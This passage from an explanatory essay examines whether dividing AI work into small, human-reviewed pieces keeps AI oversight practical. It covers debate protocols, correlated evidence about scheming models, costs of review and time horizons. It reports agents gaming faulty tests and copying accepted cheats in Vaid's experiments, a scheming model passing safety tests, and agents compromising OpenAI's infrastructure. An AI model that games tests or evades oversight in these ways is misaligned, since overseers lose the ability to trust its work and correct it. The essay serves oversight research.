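The main condition is *stability*, which means that small errors in the claims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. More precisely, if each claim's answer has at most a chance $\varepsilon$ of changing, the conclusion's chance of changing is at most $\rho\varepsilon$. Suppose a drug seems to work because two-thirds of all studies support it. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of the supporting studies to remove the majority, so $\rho=4$. If a conclusion instead needs all of ten claims to be true,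 $\rho=10$. With $d$ levels, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as $\rho^d$. Five levels would take about 1,000 debates for the drug example and 100,000 for the conclusion that needs all ten claims.

The honest prover must also know the right answer to every claim that could come up. The method assumes that the person at the end judges correctly and that the estimator can draw on the same abilities as the prover. It works only if the prover divides each argument into very few pieces, because the estimator's computation grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of claims at each level. This factor is 64 for two claims and more than a billion for ten.

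The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are true. This is safer than accepting false ones, and the researchers suggest using computer-checked formal proofs for claims that depend on every step. But it leaves part of the original problem unsolved, which is how to accept honest arguments that look like dishonest ones. Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments, because a judge who rejects everything suspicious was already safe.

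The second result also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. The procedure in the proof requires the true answers, so nobody can use it to train one. The guarantee holds on average across questions, so the judge may still reward the wrong side in a particular debate. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the error. The paper has no experiments with trained models, so it is unclear how well the rules would work in practice.

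### Ten sound papers and one assumption

Many independent pieces of evidence make a conclusion stable, but it can be hard to tell whether they are independent. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider this problem in plans to have AI agents do alignment research. They imagine agents producing evidence about whether the next, more capable model is *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Somebody then combines the evidence into an overall risk estimate, which the developer uses to decide whether to deploy the model.

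Dividing the work into subtasks doesn't remove the need for judgement. One subtask might be to decide how far results from a small model apply to a much larger one. Experts may disagree about this, and there may be no test to settle it. Bowkis and colleagues think that division still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they say that how often this is true in alignment research is an open question.

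Even correct papers can support a badly overconfident conclusion. Suppose ten papers each report a test in which the model showed no sign of scheming, and all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be worthless. A reviewer who reads only one paper can state its uncertainty correctly without knowing that the other nine depend on the same theory.

Suppose that, before any tests, the model is equally likely to be safe or scheming. A safe model passes every test. A scheming model passes each test half the time if the assumption behind the test is right, and always passes if the assumption is wrong. Each assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong.

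If the ten papers rely on ten independent assumptions, the chance that a scheming model passes all the tests is

$$(0.9\times0.5+0.1)^{10}\approx0.0025$$

If they all rely on one assumption, it is

$$0.9\times0.5^{10}+0.1\approx0.101$$

A safe model always passes, so if a scheming model has a chance $s$ of passing all ten tests, the probability that a model that passes them all is scheming is $s/(1+s)$. That is about 0.25% if the papers' assumptions are independent and 9.2% if they share one. Anyone who wrongly treated the papers as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 36. Even with a hundred papers that share the assumption, the risk would still be about 9.1%.

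The clinic would make this mistake if it ran ten checks on the new database that all compared it with the exported file. The checks might all pass, and every reviewer might be right to approve them, but no check would reveal that one doctor's appointments had never been in the file.

Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, such as when two papers use the same technique. Others come from agents with the same training, or from reviewers who share blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can be linked even when no two of them are. The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had excluded this possibility would become unreliable at the same time.

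They expect AI agents to make the problem worse. Agents can produce more papers than people can compare, and training them to win human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. In most fields, later work would eventually expose such errors, but here a developer might deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds them.

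Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing ways of dividing and checking work, including debate, don't handle shared uncertainty well. Irving co-wrote both their paper and the one on prover-estimator debate. One possible remedy is to map the links between pieces of evidence as a network before combining the evidence. Another is to have agents replace a large body of research with a few new experiments that capture what it found, so that people have less to check and combine. Choosing only the most important existing papers would also leave less to check, but people would have to trust whoever chose them.

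### When agents copy rejected work

A bad piece of work can cause trouble if a reviewer approves it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that rejected work can also do harm if other agents see it.

Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one test contained a wrong answer, so any correct program would fail. The instructions forbade agents to cheat, for example by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer it expected. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed or report the faulty test. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' programs, which showed whether each one had been accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

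In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the programs before other agents saw them. It approved only one of 172 cheats, a much better result than most reviewers achieved in code-review studies. But of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always with a note that the reviewer had rejected it, 59 (34%) also cheated. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

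Vaid suggests two reasons why agents copy cheats. When a cheat is accepted, other agents can infer that the team tolerates cheating, and agents often gave this as their reason for copying one. They can also learn from the cheat how to pass a test that no honest program can pass. Rejecting the cheat removes the apparent permission, but agents can still see the method. Agents can also take an approval rule as permission to cheat, even if they haven't seen another agent cheat. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated after being told that the system would accept any program that passed the visible tests.

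Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. When the record did not show whether the system had accepted a cheat, a warning in the team's chat reduced cheating to 20%. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the same warning.

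These results may not apply to every model or task. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so models don't always copy cheats. Every task was a programming problem with a test that an honest agent could not pass, and agents may have less reason to copy a cheat when honest work can succeed.

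Splitting work into short tasks seems to limit the spread of cheating, as long as each task goes to a new agent that doesn't inherit too much from the previous one. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first problem had an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated.

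Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, but did not test whether removing rejected work from the record stops agents from copying it. The clinic could try this by recording that a piece failed and why, but leaving out the piece. However, a detailed explanation of how an agent fooled a check could teach the next agent to do the same.

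## The cost in labour, computing and delay

The fifth premise is that dividing and reviewing the work takes little enough labour, computing and time that the AI is still worth using. Somebody has to plan the division, brief each worker, review each piece, manage the interfaces and send back work that fails. People and agents also wait for one another. Computing adds to the expense, but most of these jobs take people's time, which doesn't automatically get cheaper when models improve.

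### Forty pieces and sixty interfaces

Interfaces can multiply faster than the pieces themselves. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system for IBM in the 1960s, counted the possible links in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). If each of $n$ workers has to coordinate separately with every other, the number of pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Doubling the number of pieces roughly doubles the briefings and reviews but roughly quadruples the possible links between pieces. With one worker per piece, four workers make six pairs, 40 make 780 and 80 make 3,160. This growth was part of Brooks's explanation for why adding people to a late software project makes it later.

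The count is an upper limit. Information has to pass between four of the six pairs of subtasks in the clinic's job, but in a larger job that is divided well, most pairs don't need to share any. For example, the clinic group might split a 40-hour job into 40 one-hour subtasks with only 60 interfaces between them.

| Work | Amount | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The job itself | 40 subtasks of 1 hour | 40 h |
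| Briefing | 40 × 10 minutes | 6 h 40 min |
| Review | 40 × 15 minutes | 10 h |
| Interfaces | 60 × 10 minutes | 10 h |
| Total | | 66 h 40 min |

If AI does the original 40 hours of work, people still spend about 27 hours, so the group saves about 13 hours of labour rather than 40. If all 780 possible links needed ten minutes each, they alone would take 130 hours.

These figures leave out planning and rework. Suppose reviewers reject a fifth of all results, including a fifth of the second attempts. The agents then need about 50 attempts to produce 40 acceptable pieces. If every extra attempt needs another briefing and review, people spend four more hours, or 31 in total. They could then spend nine hours on planning before the divided job took them as long as doing the work themselves. With a rejection rate of about 44%, no time would be left for planning.

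Repairing a piece by hand can be slow too. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 programming tasks that had taken the developers of two large open-source projects 1.3 hours on average. METR's staff examined 15 of the results, found none that a project could accept as it was, and estimated that repairs would take an average of 42 minutes each. They estimated about 26 minutes even for the four that passed all the tests, mostly to add missing tests, improve poor documentation and tidy the code. These were rough guesses about a small sample, and the model is now old, but they show why a rework estimate has to include work that passes its tests as well as work that fails.

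### How large a piece should be

Dividing the job into larger pieces reduces the number of briefings and interfaces, but each piece takes longer to review. If review time rose in proportion to a piece's length, total review time would be the same however the group divided the job, and a single 40-hour piece would take the least work overall. Review time probably rises faster than that, because the reviewer also has to check how the parts within a piece fit together, and Brooks's count applies to those parts as well.

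Suppose a piece that is twice as long takes four times as long to review. Each piece also needs ten minutes of briefing and, on average, 15 minutes of work on interfaces. If every piece is $s$ hours long, the total human time in minutes is

$$\frac{40}{s}\left(25+15s^2\right)$$

| Length of a piece | Pieces | Briefing and interfaces | Review | Total human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80 | 33 h 20 min | 5 h | 38 h 20 min |
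| 1 hour | 40 | 16 h 40 min | 10 h | 26 h 40 min |
| 2 hours | 20 | 8 h 20 min | 20 h | 28 h 20 min |
| 4 hours | 10 | 4 h 10 min | 40 h | 44 h 10 min |

The total is lowest when $s=\sqrt{25/15}$, or about 1.3 hours, but it stays within 10% of the minimum for any length between one and two hours. If better templates cut the briefing and interface time for each piece from 25 minutes to ten, the best length would fall to about 50 minutes and the total to 16 hours.

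A busy reviewer might spend the same 15 minutes on a four-hour piece as on a one-hour piece. The group would then appear to save 37 hours but would miss more flaws, since reviewers find less in large changes.

Smaller pieces can be safer, and they make sense where a mistake would do serious damage, even if they take more labour, computing and time. But very small pieces may not reduce mistakes much. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed how 26 AI systems did on 228 software tasks. Tasks that take a person two minutes were almost as hard for the AI systems as tasks that take 30. Beyond that, difficulty rose steadily with length. Cutting a half-hour piece into two-minute pieces would require 15 briefings instead of one, perhaps for little gain in reliability. This evidence is indirect, because Fithian compared different tasks and not one task cut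 to different sizes.

### Waiting for a reviewer

Waiting costs nobody any labour, but it can cancel the speed that made an agent attractive. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, work arrives at random, at an average of $\lambda$ pieces an hour, and a reviewer can finish an average of $\mu$ an hour, with some reviews much longer than others. The average time between submitting a piece and getting a verdict is

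$$\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}\text{ hours}$$

A reviewer who needs 15 minutes per piece can finish four an hour. If two pieces arrive each hour, a verdict takes half an hour on average. At three an hour it takes an hour, and at 3.9 it takes ten hours. A team that keeps its reviewers fully busy will have very long queues, and faster agents will make them longer. If a job has 40 subtasks that must run one after another and each waits an hour for a verdict, the waits add up to a full working week.

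Agents also make it easy to submit work that takes a lot of effort to judge. According to The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped offering rewards for finding bugs. AI-generated reports of security flaws had been taking up their time without producing useful results.

The same article describes eight projects in which scientists used agents to repair or rewrite research software. The agents finished well-defined tasks quickly, and much of the human work moved from writing code to checking it. The accounts come from people involved in the projects, who did not claim to be a representative sample. Still, one would expect the shift to checking when writing code becomes much faster and checking it doesn't.

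### Agents and people at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that until June, all the agents in the company's research organisation together ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

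An average of 3.1 agent-workdays is about 25 hours of running time per person per day. If each of those hours produced one subtask like the clinic group's, reviewing them would take 6.2 hours of an eight-hour day. Adding briefing would bring the total to more than ten hours, and adding interfaces would bring it to more than 16. At that ratio, nobody could divide all the work into one-hour pieces, review every piece and still have time for research.

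The real review burden could be larger or smaller. An agent may do several hours of human work in one hour, which leaves more to review, or it may spend that hour watching a training run, which leaves almost nothing. The burden is also uneven, because a researcher in the top tenth spends more than ten times as much on agents as the median researcher but has no more hours to read the results. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day by November.

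Over six months at OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. But a researcher can intervene without reviewing any work, for example by telling a stuck agent where to find a file.

Agents also need less human intervention than before. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without intervention in October, up from 13% in March. For tasks of two to four hours, the share rose from 23% to 46%. Compulsory review therefore adds more work than it used to, because it is now the only interruption in a growing share of tasks. In March, a researcher would usually have had to step in anyway, so a scheduled check might have added little work.

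Agents also save people some time that they could use for reviewing. OpenAI's researchers used to bring technical problems to support sessions run by other teams. Attendance has fallen as agents take over the troubleshooting, and one team has stopped holding its sessions and used the time to improve other systems.

### The computing bill for a team of agents

AI can take over much of the planning and briefing, but this uses more computing. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a 2025 system in which a lead agent splits a research question among several subagents, which search at the same time and report back. On the company's internal test, a system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. When asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the multi-agent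 system found them by dividing up the list, while the single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed to find them.

The team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many, so the team cost nearly four times as much to run as a single agent. Much of the benefit probably came from the extra tokens. On a separate test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. When Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents equal computation, the teams did no better on average.

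At first, the lead agent's instructions were too vague. When it told subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic found that each subagent needed an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Early versions also started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions, so the developers gave the lead agent rules of thumb for dividing work, such as using one agent for a simple fact and more than ten for complex research.

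Anthropic found that running several agents and searches at once cut the time needed to answer complex questions by up to 90%. But the lead agent waited for each group of subagents to finish, so a single slow search could delay the whole task. Anthropic also found that teams of agents were a poor fit for work with many dependencies, including most programming.

Anthropic's system shows that a company will pay a lot to divide work if the results improve. It is weaker evidence that a company would pay to do so for safety, because Anthropic divided the questions to get better answers. No person reviewed each subagent's work, and doing so would have added to the cost.

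### What short tasks give up

The more a model can do alone, the more a developer gives up by keeping its tasks short. The usual measure of what a model can do alone is METR's *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, in hours a human expert would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. This length indicates how hard the task is, not how long the agent runs.

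The horizon has grown quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put it at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The test had too few long tasks to measure Opus 4.6 precisely, so its plausible range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

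At that rate, the horizon would grow tenfold in a year. Such a model now has about a 50% chance of finishing a job as long as the clinic group's, which is 40 hours. If the trend continues for another year, the equivalent job would be 400 hours long. Split into one-hour pieces that each take the same 40 minutes of human time, that job would need about 267 hours of human time.

Splitting also does the most harm to tasks like METR's. They exclude work that someone could trivially split, so METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The clinic would lose almost nothing by handling its 200 leaflets as short tasks, however long the time horizon becomes.

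The sacrifice is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. A clinic would not accept an even chance of failure, and models are reliable only on shorter tasks. METR's tasks are also tidy, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that horizons at 80% success extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time held up well under different assumptions, but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

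Progress has also been weaker on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. At OpenAI, high-level planning makes up only a tiny part of what agents write. A model that can complete a week of well-specified programming may therefore not be ready to decide how to divide a project, and people will probably keep doing that work for a while.

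### Ways to review less

Selective review can reduce the group's ten hours of reviewing, but not the nearly 17 hours it spends on briefing and interfaces. To save those hours as well, the group would have to let an AI plan and brief the work, as Anthropic does. The person in charge would then know less about how the pieces fit together.

The simplest way to save reviewing time is to check a random sample. If the group checks ten of the 40 pieces, reviewing takes two and a half hours. Suppose eight pieces share a fault, such as swapped days and months. The sample has a 92% chance of including at least one of them, and the group can then go back and check the rest. If only one piece is faulty, the chance of including it is just 25%. Sampling is therefore useful for estimating how often agents make mistakes, but it is a poor way to prevent a rare disaster. Reviewing only a random quarter of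 the steps would raise the group's estimated risk of an uncaught flaw from 18% to about 80%, unless finding a flaw leads the group to check more.

Reviewing by risk assigns reviewers to the subtasks where mistakes would matter most. If only eight of the 40 subtasks can change live data, the group could spend half an hour reviewing each of those eight and still save six hours. But this leaves it unprotected against work that only looks harmless, such as the PocketOS agent's routine task. The method works best when the judgment of which subtasks can do damage is based on permissions rather than on someone's guess.

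The group could also review the kinds of work that agents often get wrong. OpenAI's agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs its models for users. METR found a similar pattern among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. A GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A team could therefore use records of past failures to decide what to review, as long as the new tasks resemble the old ones.

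An AI reviewer can read every piece and refer only the doubtful ones to a person. If it refers eight of the 40, human review falls to two hours. But people never see the flaws it approves, and it may miss the same kinds of flaw as the agent that did the work. Anthropic used a model to score hundreds of its research system's answers, and scores from a single prompt with a written list of criteria agreed best with human judgement. Yet it was human testers who noticed that early versions chose low-quality websites, written to rank highly in search results, over better sources such as academic papers. The company then added advice on source quality to the agents' instructions. Having people check some of the approved work as well would take more labour but might catch recurring flaws like this one.

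Automatic tests take almost no labour, computing or time to repeat, so a team can run them on every piece. The labour goes into writing good ones. One researcher who wanted an agent to speed up hifiasm, a program for assembling genomes, first built a test setup with separate data for training and validation. The agent then cut the program's running time by nearly 15%.

Tests check only what their author thought of. When scientists had agents rewrite bayesm, a statistics package, they checked that the new version agreed with the old one, but these checks missed a calculation error. They found it only by running the program on thousands of artificial datasets with known answers. Similarly, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass a popular programming benchmark, according to The Decoder.

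A machine-checked proof covers every possible input, not only the ones somebody tried. The clinic could have an agent prove that its conversion program never changes the day an appointment falls on. But someone would first have to state exactly how the old system writes its dates. If they put the month first by mistake, the proof would guarantee that the program repeats that mistake for every date. With a proof, the reviewer doesn't have to read the program but must read the specification very carefully. Many useful properties, such as whether a ten-year plan is wise, have no specification.

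### Whether competing developers would pay

Pessimists expect developers to cut reviews as soon as reviews slow them down. A company that waits for a person every hour competes with companies that let agents run overnight, and customers notice speed more easily than careful checking. Human review is an obvious target for savings because it becomes a larger share of the cost as everything else gets faster. Even the MONA paper advises against using its method in most cases, partly because it would reduce performance.

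OpenAI's leadership seems doubtful about relying on each company's restraint. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. OpenAI also wants governments to require it and other companies to report publicly on how much AI is speeding up their research.

Optimists can point out that companies already accept some delay. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. An accident can cost more than the checks that would have prevented it, as a nine-second one did at PocketOS. The benefits of dividing work can also outweigh the added expense, as they did for Anthropic's research system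 and for OpenAI's step-by-step feedback in mathematics.

OpenAI's figures from August show that after it restricted its Astra model to more secure environments, the computing assigned to models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. The computing assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. The restrictions were therefore less of a burden than the first figure suggests, and a company may accept them more readily. But they also did little to slow OpenAI's research as a whole, so the competitive pressure remained. Reviewing small tasks differs from these security restrictions because it depends on people. A company can move spare computing to another model within days, but if it runs out of reviewers, it has to hire and train more.

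Developers will probably pay for checks that also improve the product or prevent expensive, visible failures. They are less likely to pay for human review of routine work that nearly always turns out well, even though a rare failure could be severe. A rule that applied to every developer would remove the disadvantage of being careful, but counting approvals would not be enough to enforce it, because every dangerous command that Anthropic's testers approved would have counted as reviewed.
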